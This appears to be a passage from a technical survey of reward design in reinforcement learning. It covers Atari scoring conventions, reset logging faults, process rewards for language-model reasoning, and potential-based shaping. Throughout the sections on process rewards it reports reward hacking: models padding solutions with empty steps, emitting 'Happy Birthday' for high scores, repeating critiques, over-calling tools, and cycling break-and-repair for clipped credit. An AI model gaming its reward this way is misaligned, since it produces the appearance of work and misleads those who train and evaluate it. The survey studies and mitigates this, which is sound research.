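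*Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) tested the practice on two games. In Breakout, it made early training faster and more stable, but an agent trained without it caught up about halfway through. In Seaquest, a more complex game, the advantage lasted throughout training. The paper defends the extra information by arguing that it is hard to imagine a situation where losing a life would be optimal.

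An agent can sometimes benefit from losing a life. The Q\*bert agent that jumped off the pyramid gained a life for each one it lost, and the Montezuma's Revenge agent in *First return, then explore* gave up lives to take shortcuts. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that ending training episodes at a lost life makes agents averse to risk. It drops the practice partly because its agents learned from a human expert who kept playing after losing lives. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework from a group of Atari researchers, leaves the practice off by default. Ending episodes this way helps in some simpler games but hurts in others, where an agent needs to learn the full consequences of losing a life.

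The practice also doesn't change how the final score is calculated. Mnih and colleagues ended training episodes at a lost life but let evaluation games run until every life was gone, so an agent that replayed part of level 1 in an evaluation would still receive points for it twice. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which set out common rules for Atari research, recommends ending training episodes only at game over too, because a count of lives is game-specific information.

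These choices make published scores hard to compare. Some researchers mark a lost life as an ending in the learner's memory but let the game continue, so the agent can see later parts of the game and still learn that death is bad. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested agents with and without this life signal and concluded that their results are not comparable. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde retrained the Rainbow algorithm without the life signal and with two other recommended changes. Its median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the human world record. They made all three changes together, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the life signal.

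### The length cap as a scoring rule

Atari researchers usually cap the length of a game, even if the player is still alive. For an agent that never dies, the cap determines the score. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, points rise roughly in line with playing time, so a score with a 30-minute cap is about six times as high as with a 5-minute cap. Several leading algorithms had almost identical scores on Atlantis because they had all reached the cap. Toromanoff and colleagues also judged one published Atlantis record of 2.3 million points almost certainly wrong, because nobody could score that much in 30 minutes.

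They evaluated Rainbow and their improved version, Rainbow-IQN, on 58 games under three caps. A score of 0 percent equals random play, and 100 percent equals the human world record.

| Longest game allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
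| No cap | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Removing the 5-minute cap raises Rainbow's mean score by about two thirds but its median by only a fifth, because most of the gain comes from the few games that an agent can play for hours. The cap can also matter more than the algorithm. Rainbow without a cap has a higher median and mean than Rainbow-IQN with a 30-minute cap, although Rainbow-IQN is always better when both have the same cap. Neither algorithm beats a world record in 5 minutes, but without a cap Rainbow beats three and Rainbow-IQN beats four.

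These extra points are not necessarily double-counted. An agent that survives for ten hours has achieved more than one that survives for five minutes, and human record holders also played for hours. But if the agent spends those hours in a loop, a longer game only credits the same achievement more times.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the cap and stopping a game after 5 minutes without any reward. They introduced this rule because some games get stuck. In Battle Zone, an emulator fault can keep the game running for more than 20 hours without points or an ending. The rule stops a frozen game but not a loop that keeps earning rewards, because each reward restarts the five-minute clock. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent took the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. The researchers saw similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo,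 Krull and Tutankham. In practice they still stopped every game after 100 hours, which gives a loop 200 times as long to run as a 30-minute cap does.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects unlimited games for this reason, with Kangaroo as its example, and recommends a 30-minute cap. A cap limits how many points a loop can score, and it favours agents that score quickly. But a loop that scores more per minute than honest play will still win under any cap. The loops Toromanoff and colleagues describe instead kept agents' scores low, because an agent that settled for a few steady points never learned to play the rest of the game.

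*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, fixes the playing time instead of capping it. It gives models that work from images 30 seconds in each of 20 games, and if a game ends early, a new one starts at once. The score is the total number of points earned in those 30 seconds, however many games the model plays. With a fixed window of 100 steps, the restarting agent in the two-level example would score 100 and the finishing agent 30.

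Fu and colleagues chose this rule because scores until game over depended on how cautious a model was. After they added a warning to stay alive, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in the shooting game Phoenix rose from 177.9 to 195.4, a small change given that its scores there typically varied by about 100 points between runs. There is stronger evidence that a fixed window makes scores more consistent. It cut the standard deviation between runs from 52 to 33 percent of the average score in Demon Attack, and from 62 to 44 percent in Phoenix. But the window also removes much of the penalty for dying. In a game with quick points at the start and slow ones later, a model would score higher by restarting on purpose. Reruns of whole benchmark tasks raise a similar problem.

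### Counting faults at the reset

Software can lose or repeat credit at an episode boundary even if the rules are right. Researchers usually run many copies of an environment at once, and the software resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. The same code then handles the last reward of one episode and the first reward of the next within a step or two of each other.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) reports such a fault in version 1.3 of Gymnasium. Their test environment gives 1 point at the first step, 2 at the second and so on, and ends after five steps, so every episode is worth 15 points. When Gymnasium was set to reset each copy of the environment in the same step that ended its episode, it logged the copy's first episode correctly. It logged every later one as 14 points in four steps, because it dropped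 the first reward. The fault undercounts rewards only in the log, so the agent still learns from the right ones. Version 1.4 fixed it.

Gou and Lu also produced an overcount with their own software, whose score counter returns to zero only on an explicit reset command. When automatic resets replaced that command, the counter kept a running total and logged three 15-point episodes as 15, 30 and 45. The logged scores added up to 90 points, but the agent had earned 45. Their normal training program always issues the command, so this test did not reveal an error in their results.

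To see which checks would reveal such faults, Gou and Lu altered the observations, actions, rewards and episode endings passed between the environment and the learner in four simulated control tasks. They did this once in a run, in 1 percent of cases or in every case. Most of the faults could not be detected from learning curves. When only some values were wrong, a test for sufficient improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, and a comparison with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21 percent. In a pendulum task, both tests missed the bootstrapping error described above, in which a time limit is reported as a termination, even when it occurred at the end of every episode.

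In three of the four tasks, Gou and Lu kept a two-sided step record. One program records what the environment received and returned at each step, another records what the learner sent and received, and a comparison shows the first step at which they differ. The comparison flagged all 585 runs with a fault and none of the 81 without one, which follows from Gou and Lu's definition of a fault as a difference between the two sides. The experiment does show that the comparison is practical and adds little to training time, with a median increase of 3 percent in the pendulum task. Errors in the learner's own log need a separate check against episode totals recorded on the environment side.

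Most of the faults did little harm to the policies. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both learning-curve tests, 723 produced a policy within the normal range or better. The damage was mainly to the record of the experiment, although Gou and Lu caution that the harm might be greater in tasks with rarer rewards. A step record can only confirm that the learner received what the environment awarded. In Road Runner, the game itself awarded points for the same stretch of road twice, so the rewards awarded and received would match at every step.

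## Rewards for intermediate steps and how repetition inflates them

Video games award points under their own rules, but researchers who train language models to reason or use tools often add intermediate rewards themselves, because the final result gives the model so little information. A model may write a page of working for a maths problem and receive a single 1 or 0 from the verifier, the program that checks the answer. A solution whose only mistake is in the last line then scores the same as nonsense. A process reward is given for an intermediate step, such as a line of working or a command, so the nearly correct solution can score higher.

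The scores often come from a process reward model, a second network trained to estimate whether the solution is still correct at each step. If the learner adds up these scores, it can earn more reward by writing more steps.

### Fourteen steps for the work of four

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for £2, and the problem is to find the price of twelve pens and a £5 notebook. The model writes that twelve pens make four packs, that four packs cost £8, that £8 and £5 make £13, and that the answer is £13. The process reward model gives these four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, and the correct answer earns another 5, for a total reward of 8.2.

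If the model inserts ten true but useless remarks before the answer, such as "8 is an even number", and each scores 0.9, the total for the same solution rises to 17.2. If the model gets the addition wrong and its last two real steps score only 0.1 each, the padded solution still totals 10.9, more than the short correct solution.

Each remark is in effect a one-step loop. Without discounting, the model gains reward from every additional remark that scores above zero, until it reaches its length limit.

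### Two ways to bound the total

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with the same weights as above, 1 for each process score and 5 for a correct answer. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. With the process reward added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after the first of five passes through the training data.

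The model had learned to write a great many short steps. Asked to find the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contained no working. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. They scored only 0.1 to 0.2 but still added to a total of about 146.

The way Gao and colleagues labelled the training data for their process reward model may explain part of this. They had another model continue from each step eight times, and labelled the step correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A remark that adds nothing is easily labelled correct, because it makes the problem no harder to finish.

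Their first remedy, Clip, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses points. Padding can therefore never raise the total, and weak padding lowers it.

The other remedy, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. When the learner adds up the rewards from step k onwards, all the later scores cancel, which leaves

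return from step k = rₖ + reward for a correct answer.

(Rewards for a change in progress cancel around a loop for a similar reason, as the next section explains.) Under Delta, an idle remark still earns its own score, so training may favour an easy remark over a harder useful step, but the remark no longer adds to the returns of the steps before it.

Applied to the pen problem, with the reward for the correct answer left out, the rules give these totals:

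| Rule for the process reward | 4 steps | 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.2 | 12.2 |
| Sum, less 0.1 per step | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A fixed penalty per step fails whenever a step that adds nothing earns more than the penalty. Averaging the step rewards fails less severely, but easy steps still raise the average. Gao and colleagues found both weaknesses when they padded a solution. With a length penalty, adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the return well above that of the original solution. With averaging, the padded solution also scored higher than the original when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

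In full training runs, accuracy on MATH was 30.3 percent with Clip, 30.7 with Delta and 31.4 with both. All three prevented the collapse, but the best result was less than a point above training on correct answers alone. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models, the combined rule changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, and the gains were somewhat larger when it sampled its answers at random. The two rules clearly remove the harm, but there is weaker evidence that process rewards then help much.

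### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* drops the sum altogether. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, note that researchers who use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions usually rank each one by its lowest-scoring step. Their training method, PURE, applies the same rule during learning. If a solution has n steps and step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

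G(t) = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

The worst step and the steps before it share the blame, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. Both versions of the pen solution would score 0.7 because they have the same worst step.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), where T is a setting called the temperature, so low scores count most. At the temperature of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, the short pen solution would score 0.75 and the padded one 0.82. Padding still raises the score, but by 0.06 instead of 9, and the total can never exceed the best step's score.

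Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 maths problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed process rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. They attribute the collapse to both the number of reasoning steps and the difference in scores between kinds of step. The process reward model scored planning higher than attempts at a solution, which often contained mistakes, so the language model learned to plan without solving the problems.

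Worst-step scoring remained stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30 percent as many steps. The five benchmark scores average 48.3 with process rewards alone (the published average is 49.3) and 48.3 with checked answers alone. Combining process rewards for every problem with checked answers for a tenth of them raised the average to 53.3. Most of that advantage comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5 and the other two methods scored 60. On the remaining four, all three methods average between 45 and 46. The combination also had the highest average on the other two models, which makes the advantage more credible.

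The new rule caused new failures, one of which came from the baseline, the typical reward that a learner subtracts to judge whether a solution did better or worse than others. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average at every step, solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model learned to write its entire solution as one step, which defeated the purpose of step-by-step scoring. They fixed this by calculating the baseline per token, the small unit of text that a language model writes, so that using fewer steps no longer helped.

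A more serious failure appeared around step 270 when the model trained on process rewards alone. It stopped solving problems and wrote "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores text from left to right without access to what follows, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Worst-step scoring does not prevent this, because a reply with no working contains no bad step. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on process rewards alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

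Even checking the final answer did not prevent repetition. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then marked such solutions wrong when a program detected the repetition, but this didn't help much because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

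### Repetition without a sum

Two studies from 2026 show that repetition can become a problem even when the training rule doesn't reward each step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two answers and choose the better one. Because a model can choose correctly for bad reasons when there are only two options, they also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human reviewers.

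They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the model also made. The model learned to write too many critiques, because each extra one might match a point and none could lower the score. They then switched to a measure called F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's points were relevant. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critiques over and over. Its responses became very long and its process reward rose, but it chose the better answer less often.

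Wang and colleagues' published design gives each response an all-or-nothing process reward, so the reward does not add up across critiques. Repetition can still help a response get the reward if it leads the judge, another language model, to find a closer match. They changed the judge's instructions so that it first checks whether the same argument appears several times. This addresses the cause directly, but how well it works depends on how well the judge recognizes reworded repeats.

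Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspects footage, calls editing tools and then submits its work. One language model scored every turn to give the process reward, while automatic checks and a second language model scored the result to give the outcome reward. With the weight on the process reward fixed at 0.5, both rewards improved at first. After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

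| Training reward | Overall score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and process, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The agent trained with the fixed weight kept gathering evidence and often never submitted anything, probably because the judge scores each turn separately. Looking at another clip can be a sensible move even if the agent has already looked at a hundred. Step-count inflation in the strict sense cannot explain the behavior, because the training rule compares each turn's process score only with scores at the same turn number in other runs of the task and applies the result to that turn alone. Finished runs drop out of this comparison at later turns, so the process reward never compares another inspection with submitting the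 work.

Zhao and colleagues solved most of the problem by reducing the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. The resulting agent scored 0.293 on the longest of the four kinds of task, compared with 0.201 for outcome-only training, and the two methods were about equal on the other three. It still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, so some of the extra calling persisted after the reward for it was removed. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and a different task would probably need a different schedule.

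### Penalties for idle commands

Another approach is to penalize idle steps and give no reward for ordinary ones. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, use this for agents that fix software and work in a command-line terminal. They divide each run into stages, such as finding a fault and testing a repair, and reward the agent for meeting a stage's requirements. A language model judges whether some of these requirements are met, and an agent could mislead it. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent could run the same test several times.

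To prevent repetition from inflating the reward, a program checks each command for patterns such as consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing. A command that matches gets −1, and any other command gets 0. Since this part of the reward is never positive, the agent cannot increase it by running more commands. The check for repetition covers only consecutive repeats, so an agent can still rerun a test after changing the code.

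The complete reward does include positive terms. Every step in a successful run shares the reward for success, and steps in a completed stage get a bonus. But the method averages over the steps within each stage, so using more commands in a stage does not give it more weight in training. In a failed run, every step has a negative reward, even if its stage was completed. The method's two models beat their base models by an average of 9.89 percentage points over three benchmarks. That gain comes from the whole method, and the penalties may account for only a small part of it.

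The program, like the hand-written detector for Montezuma's Revenge, detects only patterns that someone has listed. But general patterns, such as repeated commands, at least don't depend on a particular task.

### Does lingering pay in a failed run?

ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate phone apps, pays for progress at every step of a failed run. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, have a language model extract a list of milestones from a successful run, such as clicking a search button. The agent must reach them in order. In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a milestone reward. In a failed run, every step earns

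k/K + a bonus of up to 0.5 if the step reaches a milestone,

where K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number the run has reached. The purpose is to let the agent learn from runs that got part of the way.

Suppose an agent reaches two of four milestones by step 6 and then wanders until the 20-step limit. Each of the 14 idle steps earns a base reward of 0.5, which ADMIRE initially multiplies by 0.3. If the learner summed rewards in the usual way, these steps would add 2.1 to the return, more than the 1 for completing the task.

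ADMIRE compares each step's own reward, without adding up rewards across steps, with the average over all steps in all runs of the same task. An idle step therefore cannot increase the credit earlier steps get, but some incentive to idle remains. Suppose one other run also lasts 20 steps and reaches no milestones. The average reward is then at most about 0.08, while each idle step in the better run has 0.15, so training makes those idle actions more likely. If a third run completes the task in ten steps, and each of its steps carries the success reward of 1, the average rises to about a quarter. The idle steps are now below average, so training discourages them.

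Lingering can therefore gain credit when no run succeeds, which is most likely on hard tasks and early in training. It cannot earn more than success, because a step in a failed run is worth at most 0.45. The 20-step limit also restricts how long an agent can linger, and the weight of 0.3 shrinks by 1 percent per round of training, to about 0.11 after 100 rounds. Zheng and colleagues introduced the limit to save computation and the shrinking weight to gradually shift training towards the final outcome, not to discourage lingering.

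The experiments suggest that lingering did little damage. Removing the base reward from failed runs hurt performance more than any other change tested. Keeping the weight constant did not reduce performance overall, although it would have left any incentive to linger at full strength. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ADMIRE completed 44.0 percent of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark, compared with 39.7 percent for training on outcomes alone. However, success rates do not show whether failed runs became longer. Paying the base reward only when k increases would remove any incentive to linger, but it would also remove the steady reward that helped in the experiments.

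### When a longer stretch deserves more credit

Some rewards that grow with length are justified. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cliff* that a solution which stays correct for longer before its first mistake is better than one that goes wrong at once. If a proof needs ten steps, reaching the eighth is more of an achievement than reaching the second. Each necessary step counts as a separate achievement, but a remark about even numbers that doesn't advance the proof adds none.

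Their method, Cliff, uses a stronger model to find the first mistake in each failed solution. It then adjusts the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each part of a text. A setting called λ controls how much positive credit the valid part before the mistake gets. The middle columns below show what Cliff's formula gives when half the solutions to a problem are correct, all have the same length, and each failed one goes wrong exactly halfway. The last two columns give Han and colleagues' results for a 4-billion-parameter model on four maths benchmarks. The first row is GRPO, a common method that gives every part of a solution the same advantage.

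| Method | Correct solution | Valid part of a failed one | Rest of the failed one | Accuracy | Length relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | −1 | −1 | 61.7% | 1.00 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 65.7% | 1.18 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.13 | −1.38 | 64.7% | 1.16 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 | 64.0% | 1.53 |

At λ = 1, the valid part of a failed solution is reinforced as strongly as a correct solution. The model can then benefit from adding safe steps before the difficult one, and its answers became 50% longer. Han and colleagues chose λ = 0, which removes most of the penalty on the valid part without rewarding it. They also treat any answer that exceeds the length limit as wrong from the start.

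The results support both sides of the argument. Giving full credit for the valid part encouraged padding but still produced better accuracy than GRPO, so much of the longer reasoning must have been useful or at least harmless. Answers were also somewhat longer at λ = 0, where accuracy was highest.

Cliff cannot directly separate useful steps from padding, because the stronger model looks for errors and an idle remark contains none. Han and colleagues take it as a sign that the model was not exploiting the reward that the first mistake settled at about the halfway point of failed solutions. But that proportion would also stay the same if the text before and after the mistake grew at the same rate. A better test would be to delete steps from the valid part and see whether the model could still finish the solution as often.

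## Paying for a change in progress instead of for an event

A designer can give frequent feedback without creating a loop by penalizing lost progress at the same rate as rewarding gains. In the delivery game, the agent gains a point for putting parcel A down in the office and loses a point for lifting it again. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced the general method, called potential-based reward shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

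In one example, a learner riding a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Suppose each lap brings the bicycle ten metres closer to the goal and then takes it ten metres away again. A reward of 1 point per metre of approach gives the learner 10 points a lap. If the designer also deducts 1 point per metre of retreat, the total for the lap is zero.

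### Why a loop earns nothing

The potential Φ(s) is a number that says how much progress state s represents, such as the number of parcels in the office. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the designer adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the learner's discount factor. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted total of these additions is

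[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes exactly that amount away. All the other potentials between the first state and the last cancel in the same way, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

A sum whose terms cancel like this telescopes, and the Delta rule for process rewards relies on a similar cancellation. The total depends on where the episode starts and ends and how long it takes, but not on the route. For a loop that returns to state s after k steps, the total is (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s), which is zero without discounting. At γ = 0.9, lifting parcel A gives a reward of −1 and putting it back a step later gives 0.9, which is discounted to 0.81, so the loop's total is −0.19.

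If the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero, the additions lower the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change. The term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. It also shrinks to zero in an episode that never ends, if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The proof assumes that the potential depends only on the state and that the learner uses the additions unaltered, with the same γ.

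Even what looks like a reward for waiting cancels out. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a goal, and the agent stands still ten metres away. At γ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 for that step. But the 10 points for reaching the goal now come one step later and are worth only 9, so the total is still 10.

The guarantee applies to bad rankings as well as good ones. If the ordinary reward still gives a point for every put-down, adding a potential leaves the lifting loop just as attractive. The designer has to replace the reward for put-downs with one for completing the order, and use the potential to guide the robot towards completing it. Similarly, a potential could have replaced the points for targets in CoastRunners, but adding one to those points would not have stopped the boat from circling.

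The cancellation also applies to repetition that deserves credit. A security robot that completes its nightly round is back where it started, so a potential based on its position gives no net reward for the round. The ordinary reward must credit the round, or the state must include the number of rounds completed.

Chen and colleagues reward an agent for establishing and repairing the conditions of a task. To see what happens when the reward counts only gains or only losses in these conditions, they trained a small language model in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. When they rewarded only gains, the number of rewarded events per episode rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17 to 14 percent. When they penalized only losses, the success rate stayed near 3 percent. Rewarding gains and penalizing losses together avoided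 both failures.

### When the final state keeps its potential

If an episode can end in states with different potentials, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) differs between them and can change the ranking. Take a maze with no discounting and two exits, each two steps from the start. The east exit gives a reward of 10 and the west exit 8, but the designer has wrongly assigned higher potentials to the west side.

| | East exit | West exit |
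|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 10 | 8 |
| Potentials at the start, in the corridor and at the exit | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 5 |
| Total if the exit keeps its potential | 12 | 13 |
| Total if the exit's potential is zero | 10 | 8 |

With the potentials as given, the agent earns more reward by leaving through the worse exit. The standard correction is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the last step cancels the reward the agent has accumulated from the potentials. On the west route, the agent then receives +3 and −3 from the potentials, which leaves only the 8 points for the exit.

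A time limit needs this correction only if the learner treats it as a real ending. A learner that bootstraps at the limit adds an estimate of the last state's future value under the shaped reward. That estimate is already lower by the state's potential, which cancels the credit the run received for that potential. The methods for language agents described below score finished runs without such an estimate, so a run that reaches its turn limit keeps the credit unless the designer removes it.

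In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero. They train agents in AppWorld, where tasks involve several everyday apps and automatic checks decide whether the agent has completed the task. Their potential is the share of checks passed. In one example, the user wants a wake-up alarm at six and the "Gym" and "Work" alarms switched off. One attempt only reads the list of alarms, and another does everything except switch off "Work". If the final potential were zero, both attempts would total zero, and a method that compares attempts at the same task would get no training signal from them.

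The score of an attempt in ProCredit is

S = R + c(Φ_end − Φ_start),

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is 0.5. The second attempt therefore scores 0.33 instead of 0. Ma and colleagues prove that a successful attempt always scores at least 1 more than a failed one. They also prove that if some policy can complete a task with certainty, the policies with the highest expected score are exactly those that always succeed.

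Without such a policy, the final potential can reverse a ranking. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and passes no checks when it fails, while another succeeds 40 percent of the time and passes 80 percent of the checks when it fails. The first has an average final progress of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second has an average final progress of 0.88 and an expected score of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.84, so it ranks higher although it succeeds less often.

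Ma and colleagues note that AppWorld is deterministic and has a reference solution for every task, so a perfect policy exists for all their training tasks. But the theorem describes the best possible policy, and a small model that cannot yet solve a task reliably may still face the trade-off during training.

### Four ways to measure progress

The agent methods of 2026 differ mainly in what they use as the potential. ProCredit reruns the acceptance checks after every turn and gives a reward equal to half the change in the share of checks passed. Switching off the "Gym" alarm gives a reward of 0.167, switching it on again gives −0.167, and reading the list gives 0.

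*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to fix bugs in code repositories and combines two potentials. The first measures how many of the relevant files the agent has seen. A file counts for 0.2 when its path appears in search results and for 1 when the agent reads its contents. Each file keeps its highest value, so reading it again earns nothing.

The second potential comes from the tests that decide whether the bug is fixed. It is the share of target tests repaired, minus 0.1 if the agent has broken any working test, minus half the share of working tests broken. Suppose there are four target tests and 100 working ones. An edit that repairs two target tests but breaks ten working ones raises the potential to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.35. Restoring the ten tests raises it to 0.5, so the agent earns the same total as one that repaired the two tests without breaking anything. To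 avoid delaying the agent, a second copy of the repository replays each edit and runs the tests in parallel, which added about two seconds to an average run.

*ViStep-RL* and DARS, a method by Chen and colleagues, both represent the task as a graph of conditions, some of which depend on others. In ViStep-RL, a program counts a condition as met only if the agent has recorded valid evidence for it and for everything it depends on. The agent earns nothing by losing a condition and regaining it, and it still loses points for any mistakes on the way. In DARS, a language model tracks the conditions, and those that depend on a broken one keep part of their value.

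The table gives each method's main result. GRPO and DAPO use only final outcomes, and GiGPO also compares actions that different runs took from the same state.

| Method | Potential | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-MILE | Relevant files seen, tests repaired | SWE-bench Verified | 58.2% (GRPO) | 63.8% |
| ProCredit | Share of acceptance checks passed | AppWorld, 4-billion-parameter model | 67.5% (DAPO) | 71.5% |
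| ViStep-RL | Verified conditions in a task graph | ViInteract, 7-billion-parameter model | 48.5% (GRPO) | 60.0% |
| DARS | Conditions in a task graph, reduced after a break | ALFWorld, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 86.9% (GiGPO) | 96.9% |

These gains do not isolate the benefit of preventing loops, because all four methods also give the learner more information than the baselines in the table, and some differ from them in other ways. ProCredit's lead over the best outcome-only method shrinks to 0.2 points with a 35-billion-parameter model. The ten-point gap for DARS comes from one training run per method. DARS led by less than a point at step 200, and part of the final gap arose because GiGPO's success rate fell after that. Cui and colleagues report the best of several checkpoints for each method, which inflates all the scores.

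Comparisons within a method are more informative. SWE-MILE scored 59.4 percent without its two potentials, so they account for most of its lead over GRPO. ViStep-RL tests rewarding changes most directly. Its 3-billion-parameter model completed 25.8 percent of tasks when rewarded for the change in potential, 22.6 percent when rewarded for the whole potential at every step, and 23.8 percent with no progress reward. Rewarding the same progress repeatedly thus did slightly worse than not rewarding progress at all. The ranking was the same on a separate set of 200 tasks, at 15.5, 12.0 and 12.5 percent respectively.

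### How clipping reopens the loop

Large changes in potential can overwhelm the reward for the final outcome, so some methods clip them to a fixed range. DARS normally keeps the reward for each change between −0.3 and +0.3. Chen and colleagues point out that clipping breaks the cancellation between gains and losses, because one large loss can subtract less reward than several smaller recoveries add.

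Finding an object, picking it up and putting it in place form a chain of three conditions, each dependent on the one before. When all three hold, the potential is 1. If the first condition breaks, it contributes 0. The second is one link away from the break, so it has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the third is two links away, so it has a weight of e⁻², or 0.14. The potential is then the average of 0, 0.37 and 0.14, which is 0.17.

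The agent then repairs the mistake. In DARS, a repair restores the full value of the later conditions, but the first condition counts again only after the agent has shown that it holds. If the agent shows this in a separate step, the potential rises to 0.67 after the repair and to 1 after that step.

| Step | Potential afterwards | Change | Payment, clipped at 0.3 | Payment, with the remainder carried forward |
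|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first condition breaks | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| The agent repairs the mistake | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.03 |
| The agent shows that the condition holds again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Nothing changes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |

The task is back in its starting state, but the agent has gained a reward of 0.3. If the repair and the new verification happen in the same step, the rewards of −0.3 and +0.3 cancel out.

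The learner can credit this gain to the action that caused the damage. DARS passes its rewards to GiGPO, which credits each action with the discounted rewards from that step onwards. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, the breaking action gets −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.95² × 0.3, or about +0.26, while an action that left the finished chain alone would get 0.

Chen and colleagues checked whether agents learned to exploit this by examining 57,600 episodes from three training runs in ALFWorld. They found a cycle of breaking and repairing in 1.2 to 1.5 percent of the episodes. Credit beyond real progress made up 1.1 to 1.4 percent of all positive credit. On average, clipping removed slightly more credit than it added, because it also cuts the reward for an action that meets several conditions at once.

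The share of runs with a cycle was 0.6 to 0.7 percent at the start of training, peaked at 1.6 to 2.3 percent and ended at 1.0 to 1.6 percent. The rate ended higher than it began, but it lacked the steady rise one would expect if the agents were learning a trick that raised their reward. The counts also depend on the language model that labels the steps. When it labelled 1,000 failed runs twice, the two sets of labels matched much less often for repairs than for newly met conditions.

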